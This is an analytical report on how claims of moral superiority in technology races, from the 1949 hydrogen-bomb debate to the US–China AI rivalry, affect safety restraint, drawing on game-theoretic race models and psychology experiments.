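# Moral-superiority arguments in technology races and their effect on safety restraint

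## What the argument says and what it can do to safeguards

A moral-superiority argument in a technology race is the claim that one side must win, or must behave better than its rival, because its values are better. A technology race is a contest in which at least one side believes that getting a technology first brings a large advantage. Governments, scientists and companies have made the argument about hydrogen bombs, spaceflight and biotechnology, and they now make it about artificial intelligence (AI). The argument can affect safeguards, which are the rules, tests, delays and devices meant to prevent harm from a technology. People have used it both to attack and to defend restraint, which means keeping a safeguard, or forgoing a capability altogether, even though doing so may mean losing time or advantage.

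Both uses appeared within four weeks of each other in the autumn of 1949. On 23 September President Truman had announced an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union, and his advisers were secretly debating whether to respond by developing the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb. One precaution they considered was renunciation, a public American promise not to develop the weapon. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued against it on 25 November in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949). The third of his numbered premises was that moral grounds were unlikely to stop "a government of atheists" from building the bomb.

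On 30 October the Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949) under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had already reported that no member would endorse a high-priority programme. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wrote that a country which used such a weapon would stand in "a bad moral position" before the rest of the world. They wanted the president to say publicly that Americans thought it wrong to begin developing it. Truman sided with Strauss, and in January 1950 he told the Commission to continue the work.

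That quarrel was part of the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and their allies from the late 1940s to 1991. The two countries competed in weapons, in spaceflight and for the loyalty of other countries, but never fought each other directly. Each held that its own political system deserved to prevail.

The United States and China are competing in large part over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that China set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance".

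An AI safety commitment is a promise by a developer or a government to keep a safeguard, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or holding it back until protections are ready. Companies make most of theirs voluntarily and can rewrite them, and governments can drop theirs quickly. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that one of President Trump's first acts in office was to rescind an order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies.

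### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the version that attacks a safeguard runs like this:

1. The rival's values are worse than ours.
2. Whoever is first gains lasting power.
3. The rival is close.
4. This safeguard costs time.
5. So this safeguard must give way.

The first premise does not establish the conclusion by itself. If a rival is wicked but ten years behind, a six-month test loses nothing that matters. The General Advisory Committee's report contains no defence of the Soviet government, yet the committee rejected Strauss's conclusion. Its majority doubted that the rival was close, calling it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have the weapon within a decade. It also doubted that being first would bring much, since the United States could answer a Soviet Super about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super of its own.

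A race can also start without the first premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task) from national self-interest alone. They illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the side that held back gets 0. Whatever the other side does, racing gives a higher score (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. This result depends only on the order of the numbers, not on either side's values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the moral version also needs the claim that one side's victory is much better for the world. They reject both versions, partly because racing raises the chance of a catastrophe that would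 also strike the winner.

The first premise can raise the stakes of losing, which formal race models treat as "enmity", or supply a forecast that the rival will not keep a bargain. Strauss used it as a forecast to deny reciprocity, the matching of one side's restraint by the other, and he added that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation anyway. Fermi and Rabi had an answer to the denial of reciprocity. They proposed inviting all nations to join a pledge, and they thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect another power's test. With that kind of verification, a pledge does not have to rest on trust in anyone's morals. But a test comes late in development. The committee gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years, so a country caught cheating at the testing stage might already be years ahead. Fermi and Rabi relied on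 the atomic stockpile to cover that gap.

The second premise, lasting power, requires evidence on how long leads last and what a leader can do with one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme form of such power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Arbel and Tokson grant that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. They think AI advances spread faster. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. Abiri (2025) adds in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are old by the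 standards of the field, and a chatbot leaderboard is a poor measure of national power.

Past technologies may also be a poor guide to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post, observes that nobody "won" electricity in a way that let them rule anyone, but it applies the comparison to AI only if AI is a normal technology of that size. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could compound. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this speed-up are arguably visible already in the use of AI coding agents to build AI.

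Saying "the rival is close" implies both that the rival could soon succeed and that it is trying. Both claims depend on intelligence, which is usually thin. Within a month of the committee doubting that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, Strauss thought a Soviet project might be "well along to completion". An essay in the New York Review of Books describes most of the men consulted as "flying blind" on such questions. Thin evidence leaves room for threat inflation, in which claims about the rival's progress or intentions go beyond what anyone knows. On AI, Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be racing for superintelligence.

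Saying that a race is on can also help to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in late 2017, the year Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". They treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. The dangers they named included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what researchers could do about these risks, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They were assessing what might happen, whereas Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) described a loop already under way, in which Western talk of a winner-take-all contest makes China feel more pressed to hurry, and China's hurry then justifies the talk. Even a real race would not show that speed is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI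 as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race flat out when going fast is not clearly good even for themselves.

Assessing the fourth premise requires knowing how many months the particular safeguard adds. Renouncing a weapon means giving up the whole weapon, but most safeguards require giving up far less, and one that runs alongside other work may cost money without adding any time. Abiri's examples vary widely. Chinese regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, yet most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. American drug reviews took a median of 26.6 months before a 1992 reform and about 9.9 in the most recent period, after fees from drug companies began to pay for extra reviewers and reviews ran to fixed deadlines. Banking rules passed after the 2008 crisis cost American banks over $50 billion a year. The drag therefore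 depends heavily on a safeguard's design, but the drug and banking examples don't show how much a month of model testing would set back an AI company. If the rival faces a similar delay, the lead may barely shrink.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the safeguard would have prevented less harm than the lost time is expected to cause. Abiri calls this the assumption of a net security benefit, and people often leave it unstated. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, stated it in a line that Arbel and Tokson quote, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its makers intend. Hegseth was talking about speed in military AI, and he made no claim about values in that sentence.

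### Fear, money and prestige

Military fear is one of three motives that often accompany the moral argument and can have the same effect without it. Strauss's sixth premise was that American forces should be no less well armed than those of any other country, a rule that would apply equally to a morally blameless rival. According to Time's *The Atom*, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson sent Truman a paper that backed the bomb as technically possible and militarily vital, two points a reader could accept without holding any opinion about atheism.

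Commercial competition can weaken safeguards even without a foreign enemy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company trims its safety testing to release sooner and others feel pressure to match it, so all of them invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same. Companies can also use the moral argument for commercial ends. Werner suspects that AI developers and their investors present China as a threat to Western values partly to keep regulators away and win state support, though she thinks some company heads sincerely believe it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces investor Marc Andreessen's much-quoted warning about Chinese dominance to an essay opposing AI safety regulation. Speakers with a financial interest may still be right about China, but their word is weaker evidence.

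National prestige, the wish to look strong or advanced to others, is clearest in the race to the Moon. It can also favour restraint. In the same 1949 document as its ethical arguments, the committee's majority argued that owning the Super would turn world opinion against the United States and so damage American interests.

### "We may" and "we must not"

A side that believes its values are better than its rival's can treat that belief as an entitlement to skip safeguards or as an obligation to keep them. It may argue that dangerous technology is safer in its hands, so it can skip a precaution that it would want its rival to keep. Or it may argue that its conduct is part of what makes it better, so dropping safeguards to win would give up some of what it meant to defend.

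The letters of 1949 fit these types only roughly. Strauss argued that the Soviet lack of virtue made a promise useless, rather than that American virtue earned a licence. Fermi and Rabi made no claim that Americans were better than Russians. They wrote that the weapon was wrong in any light, and that no ethic which grants dignity even to "a resident of an enemy country" could justify its use. Still, in practice Strauss's argument clearly favours an exemption, while Fermi and Rabi's favours a duty.

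An obligation can be conditional. The majority wanted an unqualified American commitment not to build the Super, while the minority would have made the commitment depend on the Soviet response. A conditional obligation lapses if the rival refuses, and the reasoning may then lead straight back to Strauss's position. An obligation can also be narrow. The same report that recommended restraint on the Super urged the Commission to look into producing more fissionable material and to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons.

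### Judging a case

A moral claim in the record does not prove that the claim moved anything, so each historical case has to face three tests.

Strauss comes close to being a decision-maker who made the argument himself. He was a commissioner at the time, and became chairman only in 1953, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview with Admiral Lewis L. Strauss* (1971). He wrote his memorandum privately, before the decision, to the man who would make it. That makes it better evidence of the argument's role than a speech given afterwards, when the moral language may only serve to present a decision already made.

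A safeguard has changed only if an identifiable rule, test, delay or device was weakened, strengthened or removed. Even forceful arguments can leave safeguards unchanged. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. Abiri notes that the House of Representatives passed the measure, but it never became law.

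The hardest of the three questions is whether the safeguard would have changed anyway, because nobody can rerun 1949 without the moral claim. One partial substitute is to look for people who reached the same decision on other grounds, as in Johnson's paper, or who held the same moral belief but made the opposite decision. Another is to remove the moral premise from an argument and see how well the remaining premises support the conclusion. Without his third premise, Strauss has seven left, including that the bomb is feasible, that the Soviets are able to build it and may be well along, and that American forces must match any other country's. Those seven are almost enough to support his recommendation. Removing the third takes away his stated reason for thinking that the Soviet Union would never hold back, but ordinary distrust of an armed rival could have led him to the same view.

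## How fear of the rival's victory lowers the safety each side accepts

Researchers have built mathematical models of technology races to study how fear of losing and distrust of a rival affect safeguards. In these models, they can increase either one while holding everything else constant. The results show how much safety a rational player, rather than any actual president or chief executive, would give up under stated assumptions. Small changes in those assumptions can reverse the answer.

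### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races builds on or disputes. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

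A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The ceiling on skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so when μ is 0.5, the most skilled team possible will lose to the least skilled team if the first takes full precautions and the second takes none.

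Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win at the same safety is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. So the team gains εse/μ.
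- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. So the team loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when se/μ = 1/n. That gives s = μ/(en) when μ is below en, and s = 1 otherwise.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, both teams choose full safety at an enmity of 0.25, and there is no risk. At an enmity of 0.5, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 1, the chance is 75%. The technology and the teams' skills are the same in all three cases. The increase in enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the risk more than the increase from 0.5 to 1, although it is only half as large. If real races resemble this model, hostile talk would do the most harm between rivals who are still on tolerable terms. Adding competitors also raises the risk, which reaches 80% with five teams at an enmity of 0.5.

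### Why it can hurt to know where the rival stands

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader has safety s and a lead of Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it stays behind, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. Overtaking is therefore better for the second team whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently, whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader cannot raise its safety above Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.2.

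The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams and μ = 0.5:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' positions. Such a team can only weigh the average benefit of cutting safety, and at low enmity that benefit is too small to justify the danger. Once the positions are public, teams can see which races are close. At an enmity of 0.25, the gap is narrow enough in three out of four races to push the leader below full safety. In the middle column, where a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks if it is weak, and with a ceiling of 0.5 every team is weak. When skill matters more, public knowledge becomes the worst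 case. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 0% with no knowledge, 33% when teams know only their own capability, and 42% with public knowledge.

Bostrom calls true information that does harm by spreading an information hazard. The argument that public knowledge of rivals' capabilities is such a hazard assumes that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding luck. Its parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how reliably a small advantage in performance leads to victory. In the model, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high. When it is lower, openness helps on balance, because rivals who find that they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the harm from rivals who find that they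 are close.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm of secrecy. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built in a hurry. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Exaggerated estimates of the Soviet threat had led the United States to act as though it were behind when it was ahead. The example fits the model only loosely, though, since building more missiles is not the same as building each one less safely.

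Public leaderboards put today's AI companies closer to the right-hand column than the groups of 2013 were, at least for the AI systems they have released. The model predicts the least safety when the gap is narrow, like the American lead that Abiri described.

### What enmity consists of

Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to two sources. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would hurt no matter who won. Even against a bitter rival, being first to the next fighter jet does not justify a reckless programme, because the jet would change little. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany, which is plausible but cannot be tested. Moral-superiority framing bears directly on the rivalry, but to produce high enmity (e) it also needs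 the separate claim that the technology would give the winner lasting power.

Better values can also lower safety even when neither side hates the other. In one version of the model, a disaster hurts some governments more than others, and democracies are assumed to mind disasters more than autocracies do, partly because they take more care to avoid military casualties. A democracy then chooses lower safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners.

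Armstrong and colleagues note that enmities above 1 are possible but leave them out. Above 1, the value of a rival's success, 1 − e, is negative, so a team would prefer a disaster to seeing the rival succeed. How extreme that preference is depends on the disaster, since someone could reasonably prefer a survivable accident to permanent tyranny. If the disaster is human extinction, a team with an enmity above 1 would rather everyone died than let a rival take charge.

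In all these models, the modeller chooses the value of e, the level of enmity, so none of them shows that rhetoric changes e in real decision-makers. Calling a rival godless or authoritarian may raise listeners' enmity, or it may only express a fear they already had. Evidence on this has to come from history or from experiments on behaviour in races, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

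### When winning unsafely beats losing

Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs imply a simple decision rule, though the rule is this report's inference, not theirs. Winning at safety s is worth s, and letting a rival win at safety r is worth r(1 − e), so winning is better whenever s is greater than r(1 − e).

Suppose the rival is fairly careful, with r = 0.8. At an enmity of 0.5, winning is better as long as your own safety is above 0.4, so you would accept almost a 60% chance of disaster to prevent a rival victory with a 20% chance of one. The threshold drops to 0.08 at an enmity of 0.9 and to zero at 1, where winning with any chance of avoiding disaster is better than letting the rival win.

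The moral argument can still be sound. Some rivals would use a decisive technology to conquer their neighbours and keep them conquered, and in those cases a high e accurately describes the stakes. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes that claim about AI, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A careless rival can justify racing even without enmity. If r is 0.3 and e is 0, a team that can win at a safety of 0.5 should do so, because its win makes everyone safer, including the rival.

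But s has to be the level of safety a team will have left after making the cuts needed to win, which may be much lower than its current or preferred level. The rule also compares only two outcomes, a team's own victory and its rival's. If both sides could slow down together, the two numbers are not enough to decide what to do. Both sides can also apply the rule at the same time, each believing that it is the careful one.

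### Tan's race to deploy first

The finance scholar David Tan has worked out where that mutual belief leads. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are each deciding when to deploy AGI. The probability π that it is safe rises with time spent on research. If it is safe, the first to deploy (the leader) wins nearly all of its value V. If it is not, both sides suffer a loss D. The leader also pays an investment cost I. In the pure winner-takes-all case, the payoffs are:

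- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But the leader gains from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which does depend on D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

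If, for illustration, I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 10, a player will rush to deploy once V passes 2, but deployment is not worthwhile even for the leader until V reaches 12. If D doubles to 20, the second threshold rises to 22 while the first stays at 2. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region between the two thresholds and deters no one.

In what Tan calls the saviour's trap, each player believes its own AGI would be safer than the rival's. The belief need not be true, and at most one player can be right. Leading then has an extra benefit, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities. In the example with D at 10, a player that puts its own chance of safety at 50% and the rival's at 45% will deploy once V passes 1 instead of 2. With D at 20, it will deploy at any value of V. The players who worry most about catastrophe are therefore the quickest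 to deploy, provided they trust themselves a little more than the other side. A small accident that served as a warning might speed them up, because it would raise their estimate of D. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies.

Commercial rivalry can have a similar result without any moral premise. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

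One of Tan's two proposed remedies is liability that falls on the leader alone, so that it no longer cancels out. Before deploying, the leader would deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit has to be 2D to align the leader's private decision with both players' interests, since each loses D in a disaster. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the tool as most useful against large but survivable accidents, where even a smaller deposit would help. Another difficulty is that the players in the model are sovereign states, and there is no authority above the United States and China to hold their money.

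The other remedy is to share the prize. In the first example above, with D at 10, promising the runner-up about 45% of the value would remove the incentive to deploy too early. One way to do this is a windfall clause, an advance commitment to distribute the profits of very successful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to the Armstrong model, where sharing works by lowering e. But sharing profits addresses only part of the fear, because a government that expects its rival's victory to end political freedom will not feel much safer if it is promised a share of the revenue.

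According to Tan, a leader can take its time if verification shows that the rival is years from finishing, but finding that the rival is almost done can set off a sprint. Tan therefore wants verification paired with prize-sharing.

### The selfish case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the same assumption of pure self-interest. It models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no such risk. To each state, its own safe victory is worth 1, its rival's safe victory 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where C can be arbitrarily large.

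For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty about the technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for C. Above about 1.6, a state does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause. Above about 8.9, it does better by pausing even if it expects its rival to keep racing. Between the two thresholds, in what they call the world of Trust, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because each state does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

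These results differ from the Armstrong model's mostly over how large enmity is. On that model's scale, where disaster is 0 and one's own success is 1, enmity in the moratorium model is W/(1 + C), and the two thresholds are enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. A mutual pause is stable when a rival's victory is much less bad than a disaster.

Mutual restraint is harder when the states are unequal. Suppose one has a lead that would win it 88 races in 100 if both took the same care. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the other does, and the laggard races because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Opponents of one-sided restraint fear this situation, which arises here because the laggard is unlikely to win otherwise, rather than because it is less moral. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed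 of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models pacing among companies, likewise finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are raising their estimates of C. They cite expert warnings and opinion polls from 2023, an American executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several countries founded soon afterwards. This is the weakest part of the paper, because President Trump has since rescinded that order and a public poll is weak evidence of how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but this doesn't affect the algebra.

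Tan differs from Roussel and colleagues mainly over what a player gains by holding back. In Tan's basic model, the rival deploys anyway, with the same odds of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the risk and the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses removes the risk from any victory of its own, and the rival may pause too, so the size of the disaster does matter. Tan says that the preemption game describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Neither model can establish whether the United States and China have reached that point. The moratorium model also makes the generous assumption that a pause is perfectly safe, and it treats the whole race as a single choice.

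*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The commentator Hunter Ash makes the opposing case that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. Ash argues that a side that stopped would have nothing to retaliate with, so deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

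*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, answers Ash with a calculation. If both sides stop, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gets either victory or doom, so breaking a mutual pause is a bad bet once doom is likely and terrible enough to outweigh victory. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect the result, because a rival who has stopped cannot win.

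Enmity matters when a side is unsure whether the rival will pause. Suppose, using the post's payoffs, that the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side does better to pause when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%. Hostility doesn't change the value of the bargain, but each side needs stronger assurance before it will rely on the other.

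*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without that assurance. Two firms advance a technology that may end in disaster for both, and each suspects that the other may never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop. With moderate suspicion, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Detecting a rival's stop faster does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Strauss's forecast about a government of atheists was a suspicion of this kind.

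## What experiments show about moral conviction, rivals and risk

Race models take hostility and suspicion as inputs. Psychologists have studied where such attitudes come from and how they affect behavior, and some of this research suggests how a belief in one's own virtue could loosen restraint. The evidence is uneven, and researchers have tested only separate parts of the argument. No well-known experiment measures how many precautions participants drop after being told that their rival's values are worse than their own.

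### Justification, conviction and licence

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) that people who do harm usually keep their moral standards but find reasons why these don't apply to the case at hand. Two of the eight mechanisms he described closely match moral-superiority framing. In moral justification, a person presents a harmful act as serving a worthy end, such as protecting freedom. In advantageous comparison, a person compares the act with something worse, which makes it look mild. For example, skipping one safety test seems minor to people who believe their rival runs none.

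Bandura's best-known experiment on the subject tested a related mechanism, dehumanisation. In 1975, he and two colleagues had 72 students punish other people's mistakes with fake electric shocks, whose strength the students chose. Students who overheard an experimenter call those people an "animalistic, rotten bunch" chose shocks more than twice as strong as those chosen by students who overheard praise of them.

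Most later research relies on questionnaires. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel pooled 27 samples, totalling 17,776 children and teenagers, and found that moral disengagement correlated with aggression at 0.28. The link is modest and has held up across many samples, but it does not show which came first. A survey by McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) comes closer to international rivalry. They were partway through interviewing American adults by telephone about military force when the attacks of 11 September 2001 occurred. People interviewed afterwards scored higher on moral disengagement, and this difference statistically accounted for their greater support for striking suspected terrorist sanctuaries. But fear and anger also rose, so the moral reasoning may have followed the wish to strike back.

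Moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong, may also make bargains harder to reach. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis compared people who held equally strong attitudes but differed in how far they saw the issue as moral. Those with more conviction wanted more distance from people who disagreed with them. In groups of mixed opinion, they were less cooperative and worse at agreeing on a procedure for settling the dispute. In *No Compromise* (2017), Timothy Ryan found that people with moralised attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them, and gave up material gains. Researchers have found the same basic pattern many times, but their issues and measures vary too much for a single effect size to summarise it. They usually measure conviction instead of assigning it at random, so something else about these people could explain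 the results.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, showing hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal meant giving up something that many of them held sacred. When the researchers added a material benefit, people with sacred values became angrier and more supportive of violence. When they added a symbolic concession by the other side, opposition softened. If this carries over to technology races, offering a rival a share of the profits could backfire if the rival sees the contest as a moral one.

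Moral conviction can favour restraint as well as speed, as Fermi's and Rabi's strong convictions about the hydrogen bomb did. When people regard a safeguard itself as a moral matter, their refusal to compromise protects it.

The evidence is weakest for moral licensing, the idea that past good conduct frees people to behave worse later. Monin and Miller introduced a version of it in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). Students who were first given a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were then more willing to say that a man would suit a stereotypically male job. A government might likewise treat an earlier act of restraint as permission to show less restraint later. But Blanken and colleagues failed in three attempts to replicate another well-known licensing experiment. Their 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies and 7,397 participants still found an average effect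 of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) then corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and the estimate fell to 0.18 by one method and to −0.05, effectively nothing, by another. The evidence is too weak to attribute any particular decision in a technology race to licensing.

### Seeing the rival in the mirror

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked with ordinary people. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that their view of America was strikingly similar to Americans' view of the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other's government was the aggressor, deceived and exploited its own people, and was untrustworthy. His evidence came from conversations on his travels, with no random sample or effect size. It also could not show whether either view was accurate, since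 two rivals can make the same accusation and one of them can be right.

Stuart Oskamp asked American students to rate actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken, and reported in 1965 that they judged the same action more favourably when the United States took it. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict*, studied 995 Israelis, 1,266 Palestinians and 661 American Democrats and Republicans. Each group thought that its own side fought mainly out of love for its own people and that the other side fought mainly out of hatred. People who saw more hatred in the other side were less willing to negotiate. Paying Democrats and Republicans for accurate answers about the other party reduced the bias, which suggests that people can partly correct it when they have a reason to.

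People also tend to overrate their own morals. Tappin and McKay (2017), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, had 270 adults rate themselves and the average person on a list of traits. Nearly all of them inflated their own moral qualities, and by more than the evidence available to them could justify. This tendency underlies Tan's saviour's trap, in which each player believes it is the careful one.

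### A race in the laboratory

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In their experiment, two strangers each played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round.

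Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the treatment's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the small earnings from each round without this risk.

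Under the 60% and 90% maximums, a pair had good reason to choose Safe together. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each under the 10% maximum, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 58% of the time, with rates of 64% under the lowest maximum and 56% under both of the others. Contrary to the researchers' advance predictions, people did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

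The clearest other pattern they found was reciprocity. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in a separate analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The players in a pair also influence each other throughout, so the figures describe an association rather than the effect of a single move.

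The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, and each step of difference between the players changed the odds by roughly a quarter to a third. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two models that included it (p = 0.048). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

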